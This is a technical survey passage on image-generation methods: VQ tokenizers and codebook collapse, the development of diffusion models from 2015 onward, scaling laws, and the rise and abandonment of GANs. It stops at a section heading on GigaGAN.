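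Google's Parti extended the autoregressive approach, using a compressor from *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021). That paper replaced VQGAN's convolutional encoder and decoder with Transformers. The resulting tokens also helped with recognition. A linear probe on the paper's 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.3% for the Image GPT model closest in size.

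*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) scaled Parti's Transformer from 350 million to 20 billion parameters. Image quality and agreement with the prompt kept improving, and the largest model set a record FID of 7.23 on a standard set of captioned photographs it had not trained on. The team still had to repair the compressor's output, using a much larger decoder and another network to raise the resolution to 1024×1024. They also relied on smaller tests to design the model, choosing a Transformer layout that had done better than an alternative at 350 to 750 million parameters.

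### Codebook collapse

A larger codebook should preserve more detail, but training often leaves most of the entries unused. *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the loss function. Only the chosen entries receive a gradient. These entries and the encoder's outputs move towards each other, which makes the same entries likely to be chosen again. The other entries, called dead codes, stay where they started.

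In one paper's test of VQGAN with a codebook of 65,536 entries, the model used 1.4% of them, or about 900. Its reconstructions were about as good as those of the paper's own method with 1,024 entries. Someone experimenting with 512 or 1,024 entries, as the early papers did, could easily have missed how little a larger codebook would help.

VQ-VAE-2 updates each code in the codebook with a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. Zhu and colleagues found that this raised codebook usage only to 4.5%. Other researchers periodically reset codes that have stopped being used. Parti's compressor looks up the nearest code in a space with far fewer dimensions and scales all vectors to the same length. In Zhu and colleagues' reproduction, this used every code with 8 dimensions but only 1.4% with 128.

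Some methods do without a learned codebook. Finite scalar quantization rounds a few numbers to fixed levels, so six numbers with 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 64,000 possible codes. Lookup-free quantization reduces each number to one of two values, so 16 numbers give 65,536 codes. Both methods used all their codes in the comparison. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000 with a Utilization Rate* (2024) instead starts with a codebook built from another network's image features, which keeps 99% of 100,000 entries in use.

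Zhu and colleagues' own remedy is to freeze the codebook and train one linear layer that transforms all its entries together. Each update then moves every entry, including those that no image has used. With 65,536 entries, all of them were used and the reconstruction FID was 2.24, compared with 3.74 for VQGAN. With 262,144 entries, the FID improved to 1.99.

The best remedy for collapse depends on the size of the codebook. According to Zhu and colleagues, methods that cut the number of dimensions do worse than plain vector quantization when the codebook is small and collapse is mild. A test with a small codebook could therefore favour the method that fails with a large one. Zhu and colleagues measured only reconstruction, and they acknowledge that better reconstruction does not guarantee better generation.

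### Continuous latents and the new job of the VAE

All three of VQGAN's creators also worked on latent diffusion, the main rival to discrete codes. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) kept a compressor much like VQGAN's but replaced the autoregressive prior with a diffusion model. An autoregressive model needs strong compression because every code adds a step, whereas a diffusion model updates the whole grid at each step and can handle a larger grid without more steps. Latent diffusion could therefore compress images less and keep more detail.

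Rombach and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the latent values within bounds. The first added a slight penalty for straying from a normal distribution, as in a VAE. The second moved quantization into the decoder, so the diffusion model generated continuous vectors and the decoder replaced them with codebook entries before rebuilding the image. Quantization made reconstruction slightly worse, but they found that it sometimes led to better samples.

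The first option kept the VAE in use for image generation, but in a different role. The diffusion model generates the code, so the VAE only has to compress images and reconstruct them. It is trained with perceptual and adversarial losses to keep the reconstructions sharp. Some newer systems use representation autoencoders, whose encoders come from networks trained for image understanding (see "Controlled tests of whether ImageNet gains carry over to text-to-image").

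### Discrete or continuous tokens

With discrete codes, a Transformer can predict images exactly as it predicts words, by giving a probability to each item in a finite list, but converting images to these codes loses information. *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (Kilian, Jampani and Zettlemoyer, 2024) compared a discrete compressor with 16,384 codes, or 14 bits per position, and a continuous one with four numbers per position, or 64 bits at 16-bit precision. The continuous one reconstructed images somewhat better, with an FID of 2.41 against 2.78.

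Kilian and colleagues then trained Transformers of up to about three billion parameters on web images at 256×256, some predicting discrete tokens and others using diffusion on the continuous latents. At small compute budgets, next-token prediction gave better image quality, but the trends suggested that diffusion would eventually catch up. Next-token prediction also followed prompts better and needed much less computation to generate an image. If the Transformer stores its earlier computations, generating all 1,024 tokens takes about as much work as one pass over the full sequence, or 3.7 trillion FLOPs for the largest model. The diffusion model made 50 passes of 4.5 trillion FLOPs each. Kilian and colleagues still recommend diffusion when a user wants one image quickly, because next-token prediction has to generate the tokens one after another.

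Their attempt to make the comparison fair may have put diffusion at a disadvantage. They chose the compressor with four numbers per position because it was closest to the discrete one, although a version with 16 reconstructed images better, with an FID of 1.06. They also found that diffusion models need more compute and capacity to make good use of such latents. The lead that discrete tokens have at small compute might therefore shrink or disappear in a large system with a better compressor.

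Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, made a strong case for discrete codes by changing the order in which they are generated. Their system, VAR, starts with a single code for the whole image and then predicts grids of increasing resolution, producing all the codes of each grid in parallel. On ImageNet at 256×256, its FID was 1.73, compared with 18.65 for their row-by-row baseline, and generation was 20 times faster. VAR with 2 billion parameters also beat diffusion Transformers with 3 and 7 billion. Its loss followed a power law as the model grew.

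VAR still uses a codebook of 4,096 entries, so quantization alone cannot explain the poor results of earlier discrete models on this benchmark. However, Tian and colleagues report an FID of 1.78 for real validation photographs, slightly worse than VAR's. At that level, the benchmark can hardly show which method would make better pictures in a larger system.

Among the text-to-image models of 2025 and 2026 with published designs, HunyuanImage 3.0 and MOSS-Image use continuous image representations. HunyuanImage 3.0 also shows that a single language model can handle both text and images without discrete image codes. The leading proprietary models aren't evidence for either approach, because their designs are unpublished.

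The two-stage approach has scaled, but it is still uncertain whether quantization helps. Kilian and colleagues changed both the type of token and the method of generation, as did Tian and colleagues when they compared VAR with diffusion Transformers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of quantization. Rombach and colleagues came closest to isolating it because they used diffusion with both quantized and continuous compressors, and in their tests the quantized ones sometimes gave better results.

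## Diffusion models: from toy experiments in 2015 to the standard method

The first diffusion model of images, from 2015, had a worse CIFAR-10 score than the pixel models that appeared a year later. Diffusion is now the dominant method of image generation, and its basic mechanism has hardly changed since 2015. It drew attention in 2020, when a better network and a different training loss improved its results. Researchers made most of these design choices using CIFAR-10.

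### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model has a forward process and a reverse process. The forward process needs no learning. It destroys an image x₀ over T steps, each of which shrinks the colour values slightly and adds some Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution):

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · z,

where z is the noise and β_t sets how much of it step t adds. A sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, so a program can jump straight to any step:

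x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t, and ε is a single draw of noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Halfway through, the formula gives 0.28 times the image plus 0.96 times the noise. By the end, practically nothing of the image is left.

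The reverse process starts from pure noise and goes back one step at a time. Many slightly cleaner images could have led to the same noisy one, so each step back is uncertain. But if the steps are small, the possible earlier images also follow a Gaussian distribution, approximately, and the network only has to supply its mean. In the 2020 version, the network ε_θ estimates the noise in x_t, and the mean follows from that estimate:

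x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z.

The subtraction removes a little of the estimated noise, and the last term adds a little fresh noise, except at the final step.

For training, the program picks an image, a random step t and some random noise, mixes them with the second formula, and adjusts the network to reduce

L_simple = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²,

the average squared error of the noise estimate. The same network handles every step and receives t as an input. There is no second network to compete with, as in a GAN, and no need for invertible layers.

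During training, a diffusion model learns from only one noise level in each pass through the network, whereas a pixel-by-pixel model learns from every position in an image. Dieleman, in *Diffusion language models*, therefore considers diffusion almost certainly less efficient to train. But users of a trained diffusion model can trade quality for speed by changing the number of sampling steps.

### The experiments of 2015

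In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues took the idea of gradually destroying the structure in data from statistical physics. They wanted a model that could fit complicated data while keeping its probabilities computable, so they trained it on a bound on the likelihood and judged it mainly by likelihood.

The simplest dataset in "Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics" (2015) was a two-dimensional spiral, which the diffusion model reproduced with 40 steps and a network of 16 hidden units. Another dataset contained 20-digit binary sequences with a 1 in every fifth place. The true distribution has a log likelihood of −2.322 bits per sequence, and the model's lower bound on it was −2.414, so the model had learned the pattern almost perfectly.

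On MNIST, the team estimated the likelihood from generated samples to compare diffusion with GANs. Diffusion scored 317 bits and a GAN 325, where higher is better. Samples from the training data scored 349. On "dead leaves", artificial images of overlapping circles, diffusion set a record of 1.489 bits per pixel, compared with 1.244 for the previous best model. The team also trained a model on photographs of bark and had it fill in a missing 100×100-pixel square. A crack that entered the square from the left continued plausibly inside it.

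Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 score of 5.4 bits per pixel. This is a log likelihood, so higher is better, and it appears to cover all three colours of a pixel in images rescaled to have a variance of 1. Dividing by three gives 1.8 bits per colour value. Before rescaling, CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of about 64 levels, and log₂ 64 is 6, so the score in the usual unit is about 6 − 1.8 = 4.2 bits per dimension. That matches the better of the two figures that later papers quote for this model. Ho and colleagues quote the other figure, 5.40, which looks like the original number without the conversion.

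Even 4.2 was far behind PixelCNN's 3.14, which is probably one reason the method drew little attention, though nobody seems to have studied the question. Another likely reason is that the 2015 paper showed no unusually good pictures. FID did not exist yet, so the team had no standard way to score its CIFAR-10 samples. In 2020, Ho and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples. Dieleman's short history of the method's rise begins in 2019 and leaves out the 2015 paper.

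### What changed by 2020

In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon developed a very similar method from a different starting point. They trained a network to estimate the score, which is the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. The score equals the noise divided by the noise level, with the sign reversed, so a network that can estimate one can also estimate the other. To generate an image, their program took many small steps in the direction of the score while lowering the noise level.

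| | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | Mean and variance of each reverse step | Score | Noise |
| Network | Convolutions at several resolutions | RefineNet, with spread-out convolutions | U-Net, with attention |
| Training loss | Likelihood bound | Denoising error at many noise levels | Denoising error, equal weight for every step |
| Settings for sampling | Part of the trained model | Chosen by hand after training | Derived from the noise schedule |
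| CIFAR-10 FID | None | 25.32 | 3.17 |

The U-Net shrinks the image in stages, from 32×32 to 4×4 for CIFAR-10, and then enlarges it again. Ho and colleagues based theirs on PixelCNN++, without the masks. Their network had 35.7 million parameters and trained in 10.6 hours on hardware that they compare to eight V100 graphics cards. That equals about three and a half days on a single V100, compared with 2,500 days for Image GPT. Generating 256 small images took 17 seconds.

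They also tested some of the changes separately on CIFAR-10. The version closest to the 2015 objective, which learned both the mean and the variance from the likelihood bound, had an FID of 23.69. This was slightly better than Song and Ermon's result, so the new network probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. Fixing the variances lowered the FID to 13.22. Predicting the noise instead of the mean then made no real difference, with an FID of 13.51, and weighting all steps equally while still predicting the mean made training unstable. Either change tried alone would therefore have looked useless or harmful, but the two together lowered the FID to 3.17.

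### Worse likelihood, better pictures

The same experiments gave a striking result about the two scores:

| Model | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 FID |
|---|---|---|
| Gated PixelCNN | 3.03 | 65.93 |
| Diffusion, trained on the likelihood bound | at most 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Diffusion, with equal weighting | at most 3.75 | 3.17 |

The order by likelihood is the reverse of the order by FID. The best likelihood in Ho and colleagues' comparison was 2.80 bits per dimension, from an autoregressive Transformer. A reader who followed only bits per dimension would have had no more reason to choose diffusion in 2020 than in 2016.

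The two diffusion models in the table differ only in how training weights the noise levels. In the likelihood bound, the squared error at step t has a weight of

β_t / (2 (1 − β_t)(1 − ᾱ_t)),

if the fresh noise at each step has variance β_t. With the team's settings, an error at step 2 counts about 50 times as much as an equal error at step 500. Yet the noise at step 2 typically shifts a colour value by only about two levels out of 255. L_simple drops the weight, which shifts the emphasis towards heavy noise and hence towards large shapes.

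Ho and colleagues also calculated how many bits go to each kind of detail. They treated generation as sending an image gradually, with the receiver's picture improving at every step. After 900 of the 1,000 steps, the receiver has 0.12 bits per colour value, about 3% of the full code, and can already reconstruct the image with a typical error of 12 levels. The last 100 steps raise this to 1.78 bits and reduce the error to about one level. Removing that final, invisible error takes another 1.97 bits, more than half of the full code.

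Equal weighting therefore suits human vision, which is also fairly insensitive to the finest detail. Dieleman doubts that anyone knew this when they first trained diffusion models on images, and calls it "just a lucky coincidence". The 2020 paper mostly supports that account. It justifies low weights for light noise on the grounds that they let the network concentrate on harder denoising tasks, not that they suit human vision. It also lists simpler implementation as an advantage of the loss, and Song and Ermon had already used a similar weighting. Still, the paper reports that the weighting improved the pictures in experiments, and that most of the bits described imperceptible detail. The weighting was therefore found by luck but kept because of its results on CIFAR-10.

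### Larger models and guidance

Dieleman dates the real triumph of diffusion to 2021, when Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Text-to-image systems such as GLIDE appeared by the end of that year, and diffusion went mainstream in 2022.

He gives two main reasons for this rapid rise. One is the weighting, and the other is classifier-free guidance, which makes a model follow its label or prompt more closely. During training, the program withholds the label from a small share of the images, so a single network learns to denoise both with and without one. During generation it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

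prediction = without label + w · (with label − without label),

where w is greater than 1. This doubles the number of passes.

Guidance has a large effect on ImageNet at 256×256. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists an FID of 10.94 for Dhariwal and Nichol's model without guidance and 3.94 with it. For William Peebles and Saining Xie's DiT, it lists 9.62 and 2.27. DiT replaces the U-Net with a Transformer, works in a compressed latent space and has 675 million parameters in its largest version. Switching from the older model to DiT improved FID much less than adding guidance to either one did. The CIFAR-10 experiments of 2015 and 2020 generated images without labels, so they could not have shown how much guidance would help.

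Transformers also made it easier to build larger models. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that early video diffusion transformers had around 700 million parameters, while the later Movie Gen has 30 billion and was trained on 6,144 H100 processors.

At that size, the details of training are worth checking in advance. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) ran large experiments to compare training configurations and find one that suited models with billions of parameters. Their system uses flow matching, in which the noisy image lies on a straight line between the clean image and the noise:

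x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε.

The network predicts the velocity, which is the difference between noise and image. Ordinary flow matching draws the noise level t evenly between 0 and 1, whereas Stable Diffusion 3 draws log(t/(1 − t)) from a normal distribution. About 73% of its training examples therefore fall between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75, compared with 50% under even sampling. At these middle noise levels, the rough layout is visible but much of the content is still uncertain. Newer models choose t the same way, so noise weighting, the decisive change on CIFAR-10 in 2020, still needed tuning in models with billions of parameters.

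### Scaling laws and the loss floor

To forecast how a larger diffusion model will perform, researchers need a loss that falls predictably. Even a perfect network cannot bring the diffusion loss to zero, which complicates the forecast. In a dataset of one-pixel images, half black (−1) and half white (+1), very heavy noise makes it impossible to tell which image lies underneath. The best guess is the average, 0, and its squared error is always 1. With very light noise, the original image is obvious and the error is close to zero.

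Xu and colleagues derive this floor for any dataset. If the network predicts the clean image, the lowest possible loss at noise level t is

J*_t = E‖x₀‖² − E‖E[x₀ | x_t]‖²,

where E[x₀ | x_t] is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability. The floor depends on the data and the noise level, and the choice of network has no effect on it. To calculate it exactly, a program has to compare every noisy image with every training image. For large datasets the team uses random subsets instead and makes sure to include the image that each noisy copy came from, with a correction for the bias this causes.

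The floor matters for scaling laws because a power law should describe only the reducible loss above it. Suppose the floor is 0.900 and three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, have losses of 1.000, 0.950 and 0.925. Their reducible losses are 0.100, 0.050 and 0.025, so each tenfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss. Without subtracting the floor, progress would seem slow and fading. Xu and colleagues trained models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters on ImageNet at 64×64 and 512×512, and found that the results followed a power law more closely after they subtracted the floor.

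Henighan and colleagues had already included a constant in their formula for pixel models, but they had to estimate it from the same losses as the exponent. The newer method calculates it from the data. But the floor is specific to the training set. Xu and colleagues recognise that a model that reached it would have memorised the images, so a smaller gap is not always better.

They also used the floor to design a new training schedule, based on an analysis of models on CIFAR-10. The schedule improved flow matching's FID on that dataset by about 9%, from 2.24 to 2.03. On ImageNet at 64×64, FID improved by 25%, from 3.06 to 2.29. On ImageNet at 256×256, with a different model and no guidance, it improved by 9%, from 2.29 to 2.08. The CIFAR-10 result correctly predicted that the schedule would help on ImageNet, but did not reliably predict by how much.

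Yin and colleagues fitted a law for video with a floor among the fitted constants:

L(T, N) = (T_c / T)^0.29 + (N_c / N)^0.32 + 0.4856,

where T is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. By these exponents, halving the first term takes about 11 times as many tokens, and halving the second takes about 9 times as many parameters. The team fitted the law to four models with 17 to 260 million parameters, and then trained larger ones to test it. For a model with 1.07 billion parameters, the prediction was off by 0.03%. For a model with 720 million parameters and far more training, it was off by 0.15%.

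That second model used 5.85×10²⁰ FLOPs, almost 100 times the largest compute budget in the experiments that the team used to work out the best model size. This was a much harder test than Yan and colleagues' fivefold extrapolation for pixel models. The tiny percentages make the forecast look somewhat better than it was, since the floor makes up part of every loss and hardly needs predicting. The team measured only the loss, not video quality, and warns that its results at low resolution may not apply to larger models at higher resolution.

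The fit worked this well only because Yin and colleagues tuned the batch size (the amount of data used in each training update) and the learning rate for each model size. They estimated how the best model size grows with compute in two ways, and the resulting exponents agreed to within 4% with tuned settings but differed by 30% with one fixed set. At a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the tuned law gives a model about 40% smaller with a similar loss. The team reports similar results for single images. Small runs can therefore give a precise but wrong forecast if their settings suit some models better than others.

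### The return to pixels

After most large systems had moved to latent spaces, several teams went back to pixels in 2025 and 2026 to avoid losing detail in compression and having to train a separate autoencoder.

*Rethinking the Design Space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (Mukhopadhyay, Mai and colleagues, 2026) builds on JiT, a plain Transformer by Tianhong Li and Kaiming He. JiT cuts a 256×256 image into 256 patches, the same number of elements as in a latent model that shrinks each side by a factor of 16, but each patch holds 768 colour values. Noise varies freely in all 768, while natural images have regularities that leave far fewer ways to vary. JiT therefore predicts the clean image, which is easier to pass through a network of limited width than noise or velocity.

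In a toy experiment, Li and He placed a two-dimensional spiral, much like the one from 2015, inside spaces of up to 512 dimensions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues repeated the test with a small network. Predicting the velocity worked in two dimensions but worked less well as they added dimensions, while predicting the clean data still recovered the spiral in 512 dimensions.

This reverses a 2020 finding by Ho and colleagues, who got worse samples when they tried predicting the clean image early in their experiments. Their networks took in single pixels with three colour values, so the problem of large patches did not arise. The preferred target also seems to depend on model size. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues let their models learn a mixture of the two targets, larger models moved back towards velocity. Results on the spiral and CIFAR-10 do not show which target a large model should use.

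The best pixel models now come close to latent ones on ImageNet. The scores below come from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale as a Modality*, and all of them use guidance:

| Model | Generates | Parameters, without decoder | FID at 256×256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM-G | Pixels | 554 million | 4.59 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Latents | 675 million | 2.27 |
| RAE-XL/2 | Latents | 839 million | 1.13 |
| JiT-G/16 | Pixels | 2 billion | 1.82 |
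| MS-pDiT-H | Pixels | 1.4 billion | 1.43 |

ADM-G is Dhariwal and Nichol's model, for which Xu and colleagues list the better score of 3.94. MS-pDiT, designed by Chen and colleagues, divides the same noisy image into patches of several sizes and lets the resulting streams exchange information. In smaller experiments, going from two patch sizes to three lowered the FID from 4.39 to 2.31, while adding a fourth and fifth lowered it only to 2.19. A text-to-image version works at 512×512, still well below the resolution of leading systems.

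Pixel models have weaknesses too. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that images from JiT have too little of the finest detail, with only about a fifth of the power of real images at the highest spatial frequencies. Adding a small network raised this to about three quarters, but FID, the score that established diffusion's reputation, stayed at 1.81.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers*, compared two versions of a small JiT, and a test stopped after 100 passes through the data would have picked the worse one. That version used REPA, a popular training aid that pushes a model's internal features towards those of a network trained for image understanding. It learned faster at first, but the version without REPA overtook it after about 160 passes and finished with a better FID, 4.56 against 4.80. Their own method, which makes the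 model rely more on features it learns itself, reached an FID of 1.55 with a larger model.

### Possibility in 2015, quality in 2020

In the 2015 experiments, the same diffusion procedure learned spirals, binary sequences, digits, textures and small photographs, which gave reason to think it could learn other kinds of data too. But a reader could not have predicted from these results that diffusion would generate good images, let alone outperform other methods.

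The 2020 paper was a much better basis for a forecast. Ho and colleagues tuned their model mostly on CIFAR-10 and then carried the settings over to photographs at 256×256. The method still worked, although they had to lower the learning rate by a factor of ten, because training seemed unstable otherwise, and they switched off dropout. On pictures of bedrooms, increasing the model from 114 million to about 256 million parameters improved the FID from 6.36 to 4.90. This suggested that larger models would do better, though two points are too few to establish a scaling law.

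Diffusion's rank against GANs depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, diffusion's 3.17 narrowly beat the 3.26 of StyleGAN2 with ADA, the best GAN in the comparison that also worked without labels. The team had trained its final model only once and reported the best score from any point in training. At 256×256, the GANs were clearly ahead. StyleGAN scored 2.65 on bedrooms, and on cats StyleGAN2 scored 6.93 while diffusion scored 19.75. The CIFAR-10 ranking matched the eventual outcome, but the larger and apparently more relevant test in the same paper favored GANs. Dieleman recalls that results from 2020 persuaded some researchers, including him, to take diffusion more seriously, but that it became clear only after the ImageNet results of 2021 that diffusion would take over.

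## GANs: leading results until 2021, and the dispute over why they were dropped

Until the ImageNet results of 2021, GANs held the best scores on most image-generation benchmarks. Since then, nearly all of the largest image generators have been diffusion or autoregressive models. Researchers disagree about why. Some say GANs are too hard to scale, while others say the field moved on before anyone had found out whether they could scale.

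### Two networks with opposite goals

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up training as a contest over a single number. The generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. They compete over

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image. The discriminator raises this number by classifying images correctly, and the generator lowers it by fooling the discriminator.

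In theory, the contest ends well. For any fixed generator, the best discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of the image in the real data and in the generator's output. An image that is three times as likely in the data as in the output gets 0.75. Against this best discriminator, the number reaches its minimum of −log 4 only when the generator reproduces the data exactly, and D is then 1/2 for every image. But the proof assumes networks with enough capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before each generator update. In practice, both networks have limits and they take turns making small updates.

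Goodfellow and colleagues already had to change the objective to get training started. An untrained generator produces obvious fakes, which the discriminator soon rejects with high confidence. If the discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, the generator's learning signal under the original objective, measured at the discriminator's raw output, is only 0.01. They therefore trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), which raises the signal to 0.99. This version is called the non-saturating GAN.

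Training may also never settle. Suppose one player adjusts x to lower the product xy, while the other adjusts y to raise it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If the players take turns making small steps, they circle this point without reaching it. If they move at the same time, they spiral outwards, and with a step size of 0.1 their distance from it grows by 64% in 100 steps. A diffusion model avoids this problem because it is trained to reduce one fixed error.

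The other well-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) traced it to the usual loss treating real and generated images separately. The discriminator only has to find a boundary between the two groups. The generator can then move all its images just past that boundary, even if they resemble only a small part of the data.

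### Small datasets and uneven tuning

In *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), Goodfellow recalled that the first GAN worked on the first try. He trained it on MNIST with settings copied from an earlier project, and it produced digits within two minutes.

The 2014 paper also used CIFAR-10 and the Toronto Face Database. A GAN gives no likelihood, so the researchers placed a small bell curve around each generated sample and calculated how probable the test images were under the combined curves. On MNIST, the GAN scored 225 nats, the best of four methods (the diffusion researchers of 2015 used this score for comparison, converted to 325 bits). On faces it scored 2,057, behind an older autoencoder's 2,110. The researchers warned that such estimates are noisy and work poorly for high-dimensional data. They gave no score for CIFAR-10 and did not claim that their samples were better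 than those of existing methods. The results were evidence that the idea worked, but not that it would beat its rivals.

Many variants followed, often with a new loss function and better reported results. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven losses, including both versions from 2014. Every method used the same network and had the same budget for trying random settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces). Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics card. With enough tuning and restarts, most methods reached similar FIDs, and none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN.

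Uneven tuning can easily produce an apparent improvement. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the FID of each varies with the settings and random seed, following a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. A team that tries 5 configurations of the old method and 50 of its own, and reports the best of each, should expect about 27.7 for the old method and 25.5 for the new one. Lucic and colleagues therefore recommend summarizing the whole distribution of results instead of reporting only the best one.

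So many of the claimed gains were weak evidence even about the dataset where researchers measured them, and weaker still about anything larger. But the study can't show that the choice of loss never matters. It used one fairly simple network on small images, so it would have missed an advantage that appears only with a larger network or more varied data.

### BigGAN on ImageNet and on 292 million images

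Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, took an existing GAN and trained it with larger batches and wider layers. These are their results on ImageNet at 128×128:

| Batch size | Layer width | FID | Training steps before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (earlier GAN) | 64 | 18.65 | None within 1,000,000 |
| 512 | 64 | 15.30 | None within 1,000,000 |
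| 1,024 | 64 | 14.88 | None within 1,000,000 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 12.39 | 732,000 |
| 2,048 | 96 | 9.54 | 295,000 |
| 2,048, with further changes | 96 | 8.51 | 165,000 |

Scaling up more than halved the FID, but it also made training collapse, and sooner with each improvement. Earlier researchers had studied instability on toy problems. Brock and colleagues saw it at large scale with settings that were stable at small scale. They could prevent the collapse by penalising the discriminator for reacting strongly to small changes in real images. At the usual strength, this penalty cut the Inception Score, which measures how recognisable and varied the generated objects are, by 45%. They preferred to let training collapse and use copies of the model saved beforehand.

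They then trained BigGAN on 292 million photographs from JFT-300M, a Google dataset, at 256×256. Unlike on ImageNet, training remained stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps. Widening the layers from 64 to 96 and then 128 lowered the FID from 23.48 to 18.84 and then 13.75. (These scores use a different classifier and aren't comparable with those for ImageNet.) On ImageNet, going to a width of 128 had brought no benefit. Extrapolating from the ImageNet runs would therefore have led to the wrong prediction that a wider model on more varied data would be unstable and waste compute.

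Memorisation may explain the difference. The ImageNet discriminators classified more than 98% of their training images correctly but only 50–55% of held-out images, about as well as guessing. By step 165,000, a discriminator had seen each ImageNet photograph at least 260 times on average. The same number of steps on the larger dataset is only one or two passes, which leaves far less opportunity to memorise. Brock and colleagues suggest only that larger datasets may partly relieve the instability.

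### Hard to scale, or abandoned?

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) wrote in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* that GANs need carefully chosen settings and produce less diverse images, drawbacks that "make them difficult to scale and apply to new domains". Their measurements support the point about diversity. On ImageNet at 256×256, images from their guided diffusion model covered 52% of the real ones by a standard measure called recall, while those from BigGAN-deep covered 28%.

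They also compared training compute, measured in days on one V100 graphics card:

| Dataset | GAN | GAN compute | GAN FID | Diffusion compute | Diffusion FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses, 256×256 | StyleGAN2 | 130 | 3.84 | 116 | 2.57 |
| Cats, 256×256 | StyleGAN2 | 115 | 7.25 | 92 | 5.57 |
| ImageNet, 128×128 | BigGAN-deep | 64–128 | 6.02 | 63 | 5.67 |
| ImageNet, 256×256 | BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | 126 | 4.93 |
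| ImageNet, 512×512 | BigGAN-deep | 256–512 | 8.43 | 198 | 7.59 |

Diffusion had the better FID in every case and used no more compute, though the compute figures for BigGAN-deep are rough conversions from Google's TPU chips. This is good evidence that diffusion was the better choice in 2021 for datasets of this size if sampling speed didn't matter. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because each row compares the methods at only one level of GAN compute.

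The comparison also set a newly improved diffusion model against GANs from 2018 and 2019. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs led partly because their networks had been refined for years, and partly because they could trade variety for quality. BigGAN does this by drawing its random noise from a narrower range, which makes its images more typical. Dhariwal and Nichol gave diffusion both advantages by adopting parts of BigGAN's network design and using guidance. Without guidance, their model still trailed BigGAN-deep on ImageNet at 256×256. No one had yet made a similar effort to update GANs.

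The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* (written around 2022) that GANs were dropped mostly by historical accident. According to the essay, researchers interested in large GANs moved on to other subjects, while those who later had the compute preferred other models. Gwern asked Brock whether problems with BigGAN had prevented a follow-up, and Brock said no, his interests had changed.

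Much of the case rests on BigGAN's stability on JFT-300M. Gwern adds a second example from Tensorfork, an informal group that trained GANs in 2020 on a mixture of about 110 million images. Its BigGAN trained stably and kept improving, but the pictures were poor, which Gwern attributes to a bug and to stopping far too early. StyleGAN2 was also stable but produced little more than suggestive blobs. These runs show that a GAN can train stably on a large, varied dataset, but they don't show that it will produce good pictures.

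Gwern also asked other researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed and received none. That is weak evidence, since people seldom publish failures and few had tried large runs. Gwern's stronger point is that nobody had published a scaling law for GANs, so the claim that they scale worse was unproven. Other models were also hard to train, and the essay mentions the trouble DALL-E's developers had with 16-bit arithmetic.

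Goodfellow gave Bauman a different explanation. When he first proposed GANs, fellow students objected that one network was hard enough to train without putting a second inside its training loop. He now considers this "a lot of why GANs are not the state of the art". He says GANs got image generation going, and methods without the extra complexity then replaced them. This would explain why researchers gave up on GANs even if GANs could have scaled, because a simpler method takes less effort to get working at each new size.

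### GigaGAN and text-to-image

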